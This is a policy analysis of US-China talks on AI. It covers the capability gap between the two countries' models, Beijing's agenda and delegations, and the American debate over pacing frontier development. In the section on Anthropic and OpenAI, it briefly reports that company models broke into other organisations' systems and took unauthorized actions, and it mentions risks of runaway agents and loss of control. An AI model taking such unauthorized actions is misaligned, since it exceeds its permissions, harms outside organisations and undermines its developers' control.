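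Epoch AI, an American research group, does something similar with its own index, which combines many benchmarks. From 2023 to December 2025, Chinese models trailed by an average of seven months, with a range of four to 14. For example, Moonshot's Kimi K2 Thinking scored 145 in November 2025, while OpenAI's o3 had scored 147 when it came out that April. The margins of error on those scores overlap, so the lag can't be measured to the nearest month.

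Epoch's newer figure, featured in its newsletter on 23 October 2026, covers only cybersecurity. Barry reports in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the best open-weight model, Z.ai's GLM-5.3, performs as well as the closed models did six to seven months earlier. Clark (2026) reports in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute had measured a lag of four to seven months in the summer, down from six to ten through most of 2025.

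Other measures look much better or much worse for China. In October, China Daily's *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026) reported a gap of about 3%, the lowest on record, based on Bloomberg Intelligence's comparison of benchmark scores. On one of those benchmarks, LiveBench, DeepSeek's V4.1 Flash scored 81.1 and Anthropic's best model 83.4, but only three Chinese models made the top 15. Such a percentage is a poor measure of how far behind China is in time, since the last two points on a hard test can take longer to gain than the ten before them. By late November, according to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, the best Chinese model scored 47 on an index from the firm Artificial Analysis, against 65 for Claude Fable 5.2. The index had recently changed its method, which slightly hurt Chinese models.

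| Who measured | What and when | Chinese model | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| CAISI | Many benchmarks, April 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro | About 8 months behind |
| Epoch AI | General index, 2023 to December 2025 | The best at each date | 7 months on average; range 4 to 14 |
| British testers, in Clark | Cybersecurity, July 2026 | GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4 Pro | 4 to 7 months |
| Bloomberg Intelligence | Benchmark scores, autumn 2026 | DeepSeek V4.1 Flash | About 3% |
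| Epoch AI, in Barry | Cybersecurity, October 2026 | GLM-5.3 | 6 to 7 months |
| Artificial Analysis, in Tom's Hardware | General index, late November 2026 | Kimi K3.1 Pro | 47 points against 65 |

Released Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, and the gap was probably widening at the end of 2026. The real gap is probably larger, because Epoch dates models by their public release, and OpenAI and Anthropic often use their best models internally long before selling them. ChinaTalk's analysis adds two months to account for this delay.

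How far Moonshot's Kimi K3 trails the best American models depends on the test. When it appeared in July, it ranked third in the world on Artificial Analysis' index, and Axios' *China just erased America's AI lead* (2026) suggested that the lead of six to twelve months that American policymakers had relied on might have disappeared. The British and American testers gave the model 41 flaws in the software that runs web pages in the Chrome browser, and it never took full control of the target, while the strongest American models did so in 20 cases on average. By mid-September K3 had fallen to ninth on the index, according to The Korea Times' *As world debates risks of AI, China closes technology gap with US* (2026), in which Samm Sacks of Johns Hopkins University calls the gap "narrow and fragile".

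### What a freeze would lock in

If both governments agreed that no company could train a model more capable than its best existing one, Chinese laboratories would be stuck at roughly the level American ones had reached seven months earlier. China would give up very little if the gap were one month, but if it were 14 months, China would be accepting second place in a technology that Xi regards as central to the economy for as long as the agreement lasted.

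A freeze could instead set a common ceiling at the current American level. Chinese companies would keep working until they reached it, leaving the two countries equal. The further behind China was, the more it would gain from such a deal, and the less likely any American president would be to sign it. The Los Angeles Times reports that Beijing has often argued in negotiations that it is behind and has won concessions that way, for instance when it joined the World Trade Organization. American officials would be wary of the same argument about AI.

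China's interest in a freeze depends as much on whether its gap with the United States is closing or widening as on the size of the gap. In July, with Kimi K3 ranked third, a Chinese official could expect China to catch up by waiting, and a freeze would have taken away that chance. By late November the same official had more reason to want the Americans to stop, and less to offer them in return. Geopolitechs reports that some Chinese observers suspect Washington of similar reasoning. They say it seeks guardrails to constrain others when America's lead is small, and relies on pressure when the lead is overwhelming. If both sides think mainly about rank, each will tend to favor a freeze when the other doesn't.

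How much a seven-month lag matters also depends on beliefs about AGI. If AI is about to start improving itself, the lag is alarming, because the leader may progress more in the next seven months than in the previous two years. A Chinese leader who believed that would have a strong reason to want the Americans to stop, even on poor terms. A leader who expects AI to spread slowly through factories can accept being seven months behind, as Chinese carmakers once accepted being years behind. So if Sullivan is right that Beijing is relatively uninterested in AGI, it lacks the most urgent reason a trailing country could have for proposing a freeze. In October El Financiero's *La IA china acorta distancias* (2026), a Businessweek article in Spanish, found neither the Trump administration nor Beijing willing to slow down, though Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had all supported some kind of slowdown.

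### The development agenda

Abroad, Beijing presents AI chiefly as a development issue: who gets access to it, who learns to use it, and whether poorer countries share in the growth. Under AI Plus, AI should serve as an "international public good", according to CGTN's *China unveils roadmap for AI integration across the economy* (2025).

Part of this is capacity building, which means helping other countries acquire the skills, equipment and institutions to use AI and manage its risks. A ministry in one of those countries might send engineers abroad for training, or borrow a method for testing a medical chatbot before doctors rely on it. The Wire China notes that leading Chinese AI experts launched an association for AI safety in early 2025, with government support, and that its aims included building safety capacity around the world.

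Open-weight models are a more tangible offer. Anyone can download them, and users abroad don't depend on an American company's permission or prices. On OpenRouter, a marketplace that passes developers' requests to hundreds of models, seven of the ten most used in August 2026 were Chinese open-weight models, according to Tom's Hardware's *China's open-weight AI models are now just 4 months behind*. But running an open-weight model can require a lot of hardware. According to the same article, Kimi K3 takes up about 1.5 terabytes, and a typical installation needs 64 or more specialised chips. A health ministry in a poor country could download it for free but would have nowhere to run it, although it could still use smaller models or cheap online access.

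China's preferred forum for all this is the United Nations, which its delegation to Geneva wanted in the leading role. In July 2026 China also launched its own body in Shanghai, the World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO). Chatham House's *China, Kimi K3 and WAICO* (2026) connects WAICO with Beijing's wish to set the rules for how the world uses AI, now that Chinese models are good enough to give Beijing some influence. In *Beijing and Washington Can Build AI Safety Despite Mutual Distrust* (2026), Xiao Qian, deputy director of a security studies centre at Tsinghua University, reports that some people in Washington see WAICO as a reply to Pax Silica, the American initiative on AI supply chains. Xiao presents this as one more sign of mistrust.

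### The fear of a G2

Negotiating over superintelligence with the United States alone would fit poorly with this agenda. Geopolitechs reports that some analysts worry about a "G2", an arrangement in which the two strongest countries settle matters that concern everyone. They argue that embracing one too readily would weaken Beijing's emphasis on the UN and complicate its position as a representative of developing countries.

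A deal on the race would restrict the most capable models, but governments that have been promised access to AI mostly want more of it, sooner and at a lower price. To Kenya or Indonesia, it could look as if the United States and China, which already had the best AI, had agreed that nobody else should catch up. Geopolitechs cites the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty as a hopeful example of governments acting after a scare, but many countries without nuclear weapons view that treaty less favorably because it let five states keep theirs.

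One of the first effects of a serious limit on dangerous models would be to stop some open-weight releases, because no government can recall a model's weights once a company has published them. Liang has told investors that DeepSeek will probably keep its most advanced models open. Beijing would be asking its companies to withhold the kind of release that has earned China goodwill and customers abroad, at the request of a rival whose best models are already closed.

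The worry that a G2 would hurt China's standing with developing countries evidently doesn't rule out bilateral talks, since China agreed to a dialogue with the United States in September 2026. A channel for warning each other about runaway agents takes nothing away from other countries. Not every poorer country would resent a slowdown either, since a disaster caused by an American or Chinese superintelligence would reach them too, and they would have had no say in building it. China could reduce the offence by taking a bilateral understanding to the UN afterwards. But Trump opposes global regulation of AI, so he would probably reject limits at the UN, where Beijing would find them easiest to defend.

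## Who speaks for China, and do they agree on what the talks should cover?

Different offices in Beijing handle chip restrictions, content rules, poorer countries' access to AI, and runaway AI agents. The issues China raises at a meeting therefore depend partly on which office leads its side, and the lead office changed between 2024 and 2026.

### The delegation in Geneva

Yang Tao, who led the Chinese side in Geneva, ran the foreign ministry department that deals with the United States. According to the Chinese summary that Geopolitechs translated, officials from four government agencies and the Party's foreign affairs office came with him. None of these bodies has published what it wanted from the talks, so the last column of the table is inferred from their ordinary work.

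| Body | What it is responsible for | Scope it had reason to want (inferred) |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign ministry, Department of North American and Oceanian Affairs (led) | Relations with Washington | Anything that affects the relationship, including chip controls |
| Foreign Affairs Office of the Party's Central Committee | Coordinating foreign policy for the Party leadership | The same, with no promises the leadership had not approved |
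| Ministry of Science and Technology | Research policy | Technical risk and joint research |
| National Development and Reform Commission | Economic planning | Growth, and the computing power it needs |
| Ministry of Industry and Information Technology | Manufacturing, telecoms and software | Supplies for Chinese companies; the security of products |
| Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC) | Online content, data and the filing of AI services | Content control and misuse, and more recently loss of control |

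According to China-US Focus, the Chinese side also proposed joint research and development projects, which would have suited the science ministry. China's main grievance was export controls, but the summary doesn't mention its commerce ministry. The American team included the Commerce Department, which administers the chip controls. Beijing could protest the controls through a diplomat, but it would probably have brought trade officials if it had expected to bargain over chips that day.

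### Were diplomats the wrong people to lead?

Rush Doshi, who negotiated the start of that dialogue for Biden, thinks so. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article carried by Mint, that Beijing should have put a technical body such as the science ministry in charge. He said a government serious about the talks would probably have given the leading roles to "people who know the technology best". He partly blames his own side for accepting the arrangement: "We didn't really hold them to that as much as we should have." MacCarthy and Schonander also say that American technical experts faced Chinese political and foreign policy officials, and that this is why the discussion drifted into politics and trade.

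This contrast is somewhat oversimplified. China's science ministry attended, and the Americans in charge, Chhabra and Center, held technology policy jobs. By Doshi's own account, the Biden team's two priorities were a recurring dialogue and an understanding that neither country would connect AI to the command of its nuclear weapons. Diplomats are at least as useful as computer scientists for both. Chinese scientists would also have complained about chips if those had been their instructions.

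After the Geneva meeting, Geopolitechs suggested another explanation. Beijing also passed over the foreign ministry's arms control department, which negotiates on global AI governance, and chose the department for relations with the United States. This suggests that Beijing saw the talks mainly as part of the whole relationship, much as it sees talks on climate change, and AI safety as secondary.

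Unlike Doshi's, this reading explains why Beijing left aside its own specialists within the same ministry. It also fits how the ministry still speaks. On 28 September 2026, its spokesman Guo Jiakun presented the new AI dialogue as part of building a constructive relationship based on mutual respect and reciprocity, Yeni Şafak reports. A government with that view can take the talks quite seriously without wanting a long technical conversation about runaway AI.

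If Doshi is right, Washington should insist on technical counterparts. But if Geopolitechs is right, changing who attends would make little difference while the two governments are quarrelling over other issues.

### From diplomats to the economic team

In July 2026 Beijing seemed to be moving towards Doshi's view. A source told Reuters that China wanted real engagement and technical discussions, not political talks (*US China to hold AI talks in September sources say*). The Chinese authorities expected to take another month to decide which ministries would send officials.

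The names in circulation were still political. MacCarthy and Schonander mention a rumour about Cai Qi, a member of the Politburo Standing Committee, the Party's highest body. In early September, Chen (2026), *Exclusive-US, China gear up for mid-September AI safety dialogue*, mentioned Vice Premier He Lifeng and Ding Xuexiang, who sits on the Standing Committee and coordinates China's policies on technology, AI and semiconductors. The science minister, Yin Hejun, might also attend.

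He Lifeng led the session, possibly because he was already Bessent's counterpart in the trade talks, and Washington had chosen Bessent for the AI talks before Beijing named anyone. The early contacts also involved an economic official, Vice Finance Minister Liao Min. The shift from diplomats to economic officials therefore began at least partly in Washington, so it is only weak evidence of how Beijing now classifies AI. The commerce ministry's statements about the September session, reported by Global Times, name He Lifeng but no scientist or AI regulator.

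The economic team's goals for the talks are only partly documented. Myron Brilliant, an American trade adviser who met He and other officials in the spring, told the Wall Street Journal that the Chinese side meant to compete hard but saw merit in preventing "global shocks, and cyber misuse". Brilliant said it was open to discussing safety protocols, technical safeguards and governance if Washington wanted to. This is one visitor's paraphrase, but it fits the narrow list Bessent has talked about, and it includes nothing about the speed of development.

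In July, analysts gave Reuters a somewhat different list of Chinese priorities: Claude Mythos, American plans for controlling the release of future frontier models, and possible American restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. The item on release comes closest to the race, but it concerns only when the public gets American models, not how fast laboratories build them.

The rest is inference from the team's ordinary work. Officials responsible for trade and growth have little reason to propose slowing a technology that Beijing expects to raise productivity. They have a reason to bring up chips, and they are better placed than Yang was to offer something in return. They might also find it easy to talk to the US Treasury about attacks on banks. If anyone ever said what they wanted in exchange for a slowdown, these officials could negotiate the terms, though they would need others to explain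 what a slowdown would mean for a training run.

Ding would have been a more revealing choice. A limit on frontier development would fall within the policies he coordinates, and he is evidently interested in AI. In October he met the advisory board of Tsinghua University's business school, whose chairman is Tim Cook of Apple. He spoke of the need to "develop, apply and govern" AI, according to Xinhua's *Chinese vice premier discusses AI with Tsinghua SEM advisory board members* (2026), and invited the members to support WAICO, China's new international AI body.

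### What the foreign ministry and Wang Huning signalled

The foreign ministry stayed interested in the talks after it lost the lead. In July 2026 some of its officials met a delegation that included Chris Slevin, a member of a commission that advises the US Congress on China. He told the Wall Street Journal, in an article that Mint republished, that about half of the hour-long meeting covered AI and related topics. The officials asked how Washington was organising the talks and whether chip controls would be on the agenda.

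Chinese officials would have needed the answer to that question to prepare for the talks, whatever they hoped it would be, so they weren't necessarily making a demand. But the newspaper did report that they wondered whether the dialogue might ease the restrictions. Slevin, who had discussed AI with Chinese officials three years earlier when he worked at the Commerce Department, found them "more self-assured" this time. They told the Americans that the two countries had reached rough parity. If they believed it, they may have felt less need to plead for chips than Yang's delegation had.

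The next month, Wang Huning, the Party's leading ideologue, received American business and think-tank representatives in Beijing. People familiar with the meeting said he appeared to agree that the two countries should discuss guardrails for AI. This account is second-hand, and his apparent agreement with his guests committed no one to anything. Still, Wang is one of the Party's most senior figures, and his remark suggests that support for the talks reached beyond the ministries. Chen's sources also said that Chinese officials repeatedly stressed that the talks were important and saw them as a major result for the September summit.

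By the time the talks began, the foreign ministry was no longer answering specific questions about them. On 22 September, a reporter asked about the trade consultations and their AI topics, and Guo referred specific questions to the "competent authorities", according to Global Times' *Chinese FM responds to questions on AI governance, China-US trade consultations*. But the ministry still has a role in wider diplomacy. Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin spoke in July at a meeting on global AI governance in Shanghai, according to the Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Assistant Foreign Minister Liu Bin Attends the High-Level Meeting* (2026).

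This division of labour would complicate any proposal about the race. He Lifeng's team would negotiate it with Washington, the foreign ministry would have to defend it to developing countries, and regulators such as the CAC would probably have to enforce it. A reader commented under the Geopolitechs article in 2024 that neither country had a clear process for coordinating its agencies on AI, and that no single body focused on the most advanced models.

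### Is there a split over scope?

There appears to be no public first-hand account of Chinese delegates disagreeing among themselves over what the talks should cover, either in the official sessions or in Track II. A delegation that settles its position in Beijing beforehand would not show its disagreements to the Americans. Reuters' report of a month of deliberation shows that the choice of ministries had not been settled, but not that the ministries disagreed.

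DefenseScoop's *Experts link up in Thailand for US-China Track 2 dialogue on AI* has some of the most detailed recollections of Track II, from two American participants in a series on military AI. They describe differences between the two sides, but not among the Chinese participants. One of the Americans, a former senior official, said the Chinese first wanted to agree on broad principles. The Americans then had everyone work through hypothetical cases. In one, a faulty algorithm caused a weapon from "Green-Land" to kill a pilot from "Blue-Land". The participants saw that in a tense moment nobody would believe it was an accident unless the countries had already done a great deal of work on testing and transparency. The former official called this an eye-opener for the Chinese, who then agreed to go into detail. This account suggests that the scope Chinese participants will accept can change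 during a series of meetings, though it comes from someone who wanted that change.

Scholars disagree in the open. AI Safety in China collected views that several published around Trump's visit to Beijing in May 2026, none of them official policy:

- **Xiao Qian**, of Tsinghua's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), thinks a sweeping framework unrealistic. She would keep to narrow issues where both countries clearly share the risk, such as methods for evaluating safety and a channel for incidents.
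- **Sun Chenghao**, at the same centre, would go much wider. His list runs from uncontrolled AI agents to jobs, climate change and public health.
- **Cai Cuihong**, of Fudan University, wants a bounded list of serious dangers, including loss of control. But she insists that China must not simply be slotted into risk frameworks written in Washington, and that poorer countries must have a say.

Sun, a Chinese scholar who favors a broad agenda, told AFP that leaving chip exports to separate meetings might improve the atmosphere, according to TAG24's *Beijing urges US to work with China to promote AI governance*. On that point he agrees with American officials who want a narrow agenda.

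Chinese experts differ over how much of the development agenda belongs in the talks, but they don't divide into one camp that wants to discuss superintelligence and another that wants to discuss growth. Cai wants the talks to cover both loss of control and a voice for developing countries. None of these proposals includes a limit on the speed of frontier research. The Chinese ambassador in Washington, Xie Feng, came a little closer when he said before the summit that the two countries should "check brakes before setting off", though that remark doesn't call for slowing down.

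The state-media account Yuyuan Tantian combined several of these ideas in its list of topics for November, republished by Wallstreetcn. Its most demanding proposal was for the two sides to agree on how quickly to report an incident and what happens to a side that fails to. A person involved on the Chinese side of the negotiations told the account that time had been short in September and that the two countries planned to take up specific issues in November. The account drew up the list itself, so it only hints at the Chinese position.

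In the first week of September 2026, the CAC warned publicly about extreme risks of losing control of AI, but Chen reports that China signed the Carolina Principles that same week at a G20 meeting on innovation in the United States. The principles discourage countries from writing rules specifically for AI. Yin, the science minister, attended the meeting and met Trump's science adviser, Michael Kratsios. Perhaps the regulator and the science ministry disagree about how tightly to govern AI, but the signature may equally have been a courtesy to the hosts three weeks before Xi's visit.

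### How far the safety researchers reach

Shanghai AI Lab has developed its own tests for extreme AI risks and produced some of the best Chinese evidence on them. According to Singer, Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark said the lab's results resembled his company's. Singer concludes that both sides now take such risks seriously. At Davos in January 2026, Zhao Hai of the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences asked for the official talks to resume. At the Munich Security Conference the next month, Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister, called for cooperation on catastrophic AI risks.

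The talks did resume, but Mythos appeared in between, so it is hard to credit the scholars. Their term "loss of control" now appears in Xi's speeches and in the national committee's framework. It is much less clear whether they have access to the negotiations, since the published accounts of the sessions in Geneva and New York name no safety researcher on the Chinese side.

Unofficial talks, known as Track II, are the best-documented route for outside experts to reach officials. Tsinghua CISS and the Brookings Institution have held 14 rounds since October 2019, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S.* (2026). The title lists the same three topics in the same order as Ding's phrase in October, with governance last. An American participant told DefenseScoop that AI would probably not have been among the results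 of the 2023 summit without Track II, because officials had to feel comfortable with the subject before they recommended it to their leaders. The participant said the Americans brief their former colleagues over a beer and hope the Chinese do the same.

Most participants in recent Track II talks on AI came from foreign policy and the military, with few technical specialists or people from industry, according to China-US Focus. Craig Mundie's group is an exception, as it includes members from major Chinese AI companies. It also seems to have the best access, since Chen's source says Mundie was sounding out his Chinese counterparts on American proposals before the September session. Anja Manuel, one of the American members, says the group has concentrated on the safety of frontier models and on keeping them within human laws and intentions as they become more capable.

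## Does the United States want to talk about slowing down?

A dialogue on the race would require American officials willing to discuss the speed of development, whatever China wanted to discuss. The Trump administration has shown little sign of wanting that. Its officials say the United States has to keep its lead over China and that slowing down would give up that lead. Outside the government, demand for some way to slow development grew quickly in 2026, and much of it came from the leading AI companies.

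### The case for keeping the lead

On 8 September 2026, twelve days before he led the American side in New York, Bessent told a public event, "We can't pause. You can't, because the Chinese won't pause," the Center for American Progress reports. Bloomberg's *US’ Bessent warns ‘nothing would matter’ if China wins the AI race* reports that he also said at a Breitbart News event in Washington that day that if China pulled away in AI, "then nothing else would matter", and suggested that even America's huge defence budget would not help. Bloomberg thought he was partly answering Americans who object to data centres near their homes, so he may not have been thinking much about diplomacy.

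Bessent had been saying similar things for months, though. In May he told CNBC that keeping the lead was "of utmost importance" (Lawder, 2026, *US, China Are Discussing AI Guardrails to Safeguard Most Powerful Models*). The headline of Seth (2026), *America's 'biggest risk' on AI is China getting ahead, Bessent says*, sums up his view in June.

Trump goes further, arguing on 13 September that winning the competition would itself help to deal with AI's risks (AP, *Trump downplays the need to check AI development*). The next day he wrote that the only guardrail AI needed was "a STRONG AND SMART (High IQ!) PRESIDENT", and that the government already had "tremendous CRIMINAL and REGULATORY power" over the companies (WYSO, 2026, *Trump downplays calls for AI slowdown*). After dinner with Amodei on 27 September, he still opposed a slowdown on the ground that strict rules might let China overtake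 the United States (Kitson, 2026, *Trump meets Anthropic CEO amid calls to slow down AI development*). In Shenzhen, he rejected global rules that would "control or stifle" AI and called the technology "almost completely good" with "some bad elements", according to VOA.

On the day of the Shenzhen meeting, however, Fox News reported that Trump said he and Xi both wanted regulations, according to a Bloomberg article in Mint. He may have meant the understanding on military AI that Bessent described the next day. If he meant rules for developers, he was contradicting what he told the APEC summit.

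Some people who take the dangers seriously still see a case for speed. In *An Alien Mind*, OpenAI's chief scientist, Pachocki (2026), wants laboratories to slow down, but he writes that the strongest argument for training much smarter models quickly is the need to defend against other AI. Defenders have to find the flaws in hospital and power-grid software before attackers do, and better models find more of them, so a country that stopped alone would be defending itself with older models.

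### Bessent's prediction about China

Bessent argues that the United States can't pause because China won't. If only the United States paused, he reasons, China would get ahead, and that would be a disaster.

This is a reasonable argument against the United States stopping alone. It doesn't rule out an offer to slow down only if China does the same, because the United States would keep going if China did. To rule that out, Bessent would need to predict that Beijing would refuse the offer or cheat on it.

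No public record shows an American official asking Beijing about a slowdown. Before the September session, the Center for American Progress urged the delegation to ask directly, but nothing either government published afterwards suggests that anyone did. The think tank says Bessent might reconsider if China cooperated, or he might oppose a slowdown whatever China said.

He could easily be right about China. Xi wants AI to develop with speed and stability, and China's main safety framework still puts innovation first. But the best evidence of what Beijing wants may be Trump's complaint after the September summit that the Chinese wanted to halt American progress. If Trump reported them accurately, at least one Chinese official was interested in slowing the United States down, and an American negotiator could have asked whether China would slow down too.

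Asking is risky because a Chinese negotiator might say yes on condition that Washington lift its chip controls, which would return the conversation to the subject that took over in Geneva. There is also a better argument for Bessent's conclusion than the one he gave. According to *Donald Trump respinge apelurile pentru încetinirea dezvoltării AI* (Sfrijan, 2026), Amodei calls the rivalry with China the main obstacle to limits on speed and says any agreement would need strict verification that could take years to build. On that view, a Chinese yes would be worth little today, but the years needed to arrange verification would also be a reason to begin talking early.

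In the same CNBC interview in May, Bessent said Beijing was interested in discussing guardrails only because the United States was ahead. If so, the United States has the most leverage to negotiate guardrails while it leads, but that is also when its officials least want to use it.

### What changed after May

In the week of the Beijing summit, Aalok Mehta, who directs an AI centre at CSIS, told the Los Angeles Times that there was "almost no support" among American policymakers for formal discussions on AI governance with China. He said they saw a winner-takes-all race and so thought they had to go faster.

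The first half of that was out of date within days. Mythos had frightened enough people in Washington to make talks acceptable, and on 14 May Lawder reported that the two delegations were discussing guardrails in Beijing. By late September the two countries had a formal dialogue, with a cabinet member leading the American side.

The winner-takes-all reasoning Mehta described has persisted. Bessent expressed it while preparing for the talks, when he said that nothing else would matter if China pulled away. American officials now accept that they should discuss accidents and terrorists with China, because discussing these subjects does not reduce the American lead.

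### The pacing letter

On 28 July 2026, employees of the leading AI companies published an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*. It says the companies believe they could be close to automating AI research, which might speed up progress so much that no one could understand or control the results. Competition discourages each company and country from slowing down alone, and the world lacks the tools to slow everyone down together. So the signatories ask the US government to support international work on the technology and institutions needed to "deliberately pace the frontier".

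The website at one point listed 1,171 names, and Willison, a programmer who writes about AI, later counted 1,324. The names include Pachocki, Amodei, several of Anthropic's founders and the chief scientist of Meta AI.

The Decoder points out that the letter asks for the ability to slow down if necessary, not for a pause, and that its signatories disagree with one another. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote beside his name that to survive, "we must coordinate to slow down the race". John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI who now works at Thinking Machines, described the letter as a way of making the possible need for coordination common knowledge, and wanted laboratories to start designing the mechanisms before the government got involved. A government could do everything the letter asks by funding research on how to monitor data centres, without ever slowing AI development.

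Even so, the request is for something international, led by Washington. A dialogue with China would be an obvious place to pursue it.

### What Anthropic and OpenAI want

Both companies had taken similar positions before the letter. Quartz (2026) reports that in June, Anthropic's Jack Clark and Marina Favaro proposed a mechanism that would let developers and governments slow or temporarily pause frontier work together. According to conditions quoted by Lawfare, Anthropic would consider a pause meaningful only if several well-resourced laboratories near the frontier took part, in more than one country. In practice, those countries would have to include China. A week later, according to Gizmodo, OpenAI proposed an international organisation that could coordinate a slowdown when safety work needed time to catch up.

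They became more insistent after their own models broke into other organisations' systems. On 1 September, Anthropic disclosed that it had paused some training environments and called for "a lawful, verifiable, effective mechanism for coordinated pacing as soon as possible", according to Axios' *Anthropic paused some AI training after Claude took unauthorized actions* (2026). It probably specified "lawful" because competitors who agree to hold back a product can face antitrust action. Five days later, Pachocki wrote that no laboratory had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer. On 12 September, after Amodei published a plan for slowing down, the four biggest laboratories endorsed a slower pace within nine hours, by Berkowitz's count in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (2026).

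By the end of November, the two companies were asking for laws. The Business Times' *‘Beyond our control’* describes two essays published on 30 November. Amodei wanted Congress to require risk assessments, place outside evaluators at the companies, and let the government halt a model too powerful to contain. He also proposed that a developer wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to build the next one. Sam Altman and Greg Brockman of OpenAI wanted limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people.

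Released Chinese models trail American ones by about seven months, so a single delay of 60 to 90 days under Amodei's waiting period would use up less than half of the lead. But the wait would apply to every new model, so a company that built three generations in a year could spend as much as nine months waiting. Bessent's fear of being overtaken would then be realistic unless China waited as well.

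Some of the pressure to move quickly comes from competition among American companies rather than from China. Amodei said that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, which he called very substantial because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. Congress could slow all of these companies equally without an agreement with China.

David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council of science advisers, doubts the companies' motives. WYSO reports that in September he told Altman and Amodei to "go ahead" and slow down if their unreleased models scared them, and to stop pretending they needed permission. He added that they faced enormous liability if their products enabled a damaging cyberattack. After the November essays, he called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", meaning rules that large companies can afford and small ones can't,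 according to *AI leaders beg* (2026), Ya Libnan's reprint of an Axios article.

Sacks has a point about motives, and Anthropic's delay shows that companies can do something alone. But his advice doesn't answer the letter's claim that no company can hold back for long while the others continue. In 2023 tens of thousands of people signed a call for a six-month pause, and Lawfare notes that no laboratory paused. The companies now want Washington to organise a slowdown, Sacks tells them to do it themselves, and Bessent says that nobody can do it because of China.

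Anthropic argues in a policy paper that democracies must lead in AI and should avoid making it easier for the Chinese Communist Party to catch up. A Chinese official who read the paper alongside the call for pacing might reasonably wonder whether the company wanted a shared limit or a permanent American lead.

### Congress and the public

Some members of Congress want to go further than the companies do. In late November, Yassamin Ansari, a Democrat in the House, called on Congress to "pause advanced AI development with urgency, and ban artificial superintelligence", and said this couldn't wait until 2027, VOA reports. In September, Mike Johnson, the Republican speaker of the House, had accepted the need for some guardrails but opposed a moratorium because "China will overlap us", by which he presumably meant overtake.

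The Democrats' sweeping gains in the November midterm elections made a safety law more likely, according to The Business Times. Trump would still have to sign it, or two-thirds of both houses would have to override his veto. Because the president conducts foreign policy, even a Congress that wanted a slowdown couldn't make Bessent propose one to He Lifeng, though it could hold hearings on why he hadn't.

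Public unease is easier to see than public support for a deal with China. AP reports that Americans in both parties increasingly complain that data centres take farmland and water and raise electricity bills. Politicians in both parties are backing away from the projects, while Trump defends them. Former President Barack Obama advised Democrats to campaign on AI with a plan for safety, children and jobs. A voter angry about an electricity bill may welcome a slowdown, but that anger doesn't show support for talks with Beijing. The same voter may not want China to keep building while a local project stops.

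Limits on superintelligence specifically have some organised support. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter describes a bipartisan coalition behind an open letter for a moratorium, with more than 50,000 signatories. That is a lot for such a subject, though the signatories are not a representative sample of the electorate.

### A secret review and a divided administration

The administration was already restricting American models while its leaders spoke against regulation. Fortune (2026) reports that Anthropic had to suspend its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks to comply with export controls. OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 and split it into restricted tiers after officials decided its capabilities resembled those that had led to the restrictions on Anthropic.

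An executive order of 2 June 2026 set up a "voluntary framework" that the government has not published. The Center for American Progress calls the resulting system secret, de facto licensing. Members of Congress have demanded the text, and others have gone to court to get it. The framework exempts open-weight models, including Chinese ones, so a Chinese developer can release a model in the United States under fewer restrictions than an American company faces.

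The administration built this system although it opposes controls. In August, when the system was already operating, Sacks mocked Amodei for wanting a "DMV for AI", a reference to the state offices that issue driving licences (Kahn, 2026, *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI.’*). Officials will evidently delay a product when its abilities alarm them. They have not publicly gone further, and delaying a release does not necessarily slow development.

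Administration officials disagree openly about how hard to press China and who should do it. Bessent publicly pointed to the Commerce Department's failure to blacklist a company with links to a suspected Chinese agent, Mint reports, and his Treasury Department and the National Security Council wrote the November chip rule that Commerce issued. Asked about disagreements in the cabinet, he said everyone was committed to following Trump's instructions. Nobody in the dispute has publicly argued for slowing American laboratories, so a victory for either department wouldn't put a slowdown on the agenda.

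### What could Washington promise?

Governments find it easiest to offer abroad what they already do at home. The United States already kept humans in control of its nuclear weapons when it promised in Lima to do so. In the 2026 talks, it could offer self-policing by AI laboratories because that was its approach at home. According to the Center for American Progress, Reuters reported before the September session that American officials had floated asking both countries' laboratories to "police themselves" and share information about cyberattacks. On 29 September, American laboratories signed a voluntary accord at the White House to "self-police", and Ya Libnan reports that two months later there was still no new law and no real enforcement.

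A limit on frontier training would be harder to impose. Trump has used export controls to hold back a release, but it is less clear that existing powers would let him stop a training run inside a company's own data centre. The company might also sue. Amodei thinks only a law could ensure that everyone complied. In *The AI policy window is open. We need to act*, OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2026), likewise argues that the United States needs "credible standards at home" to lead internationally.

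Washington's unsettled domestic policy is a good explanation for why it can't promise a slowdown, but not for why it hasn't raised the subject. Two governments can discuss a limit before either has the power to impose it. Tentative Chinese agreement might be the best argument for persuading Congress to create that power, and it would also remove Johnson's main objection.

Beijing has used the gap all the same. Chinese experts said in unofficial talks, and China Central Television said in its August post, that Washington should restrain its own companies first. The objection is partly a debating point, but it may also reflect a real fear. The Center for American Progress thinks the Party probably believes that the greatest danger of a runaway AI comes from an American laboratory rushing out a model under pressure from investors, and that China's own laboratories are under control. The secret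 review might reassure Beijing a little if anyone outside the government could read its rules, but Chinese officials instead hear Trump say that he is the only guardrail AI needs.

Americans can make the same complaint about China. Thorbecke (2026), in *The Art of (Not) Making an AI Safety Deal With China*, cites Concordia AI's finding that only five of ten leading Chinese developers had published safety test results with any release in the past year. She thinks Beijing should demand more from its own industry before it helps write rules for everyone.

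Chinese officials also have reason to doubt that an American promise would outlast an election, although they seem not to have said so publicly in the AI talks. The Geneva dialogue did not outlast Biden's term. A treaty would be more durable, but it needs approval from two-thirds of the Senate. A president can make an agreement short of a treaty alone, and a successor can drop it, as Trump did in 2018 with Barack Obama's nuclear agreement with Iran.

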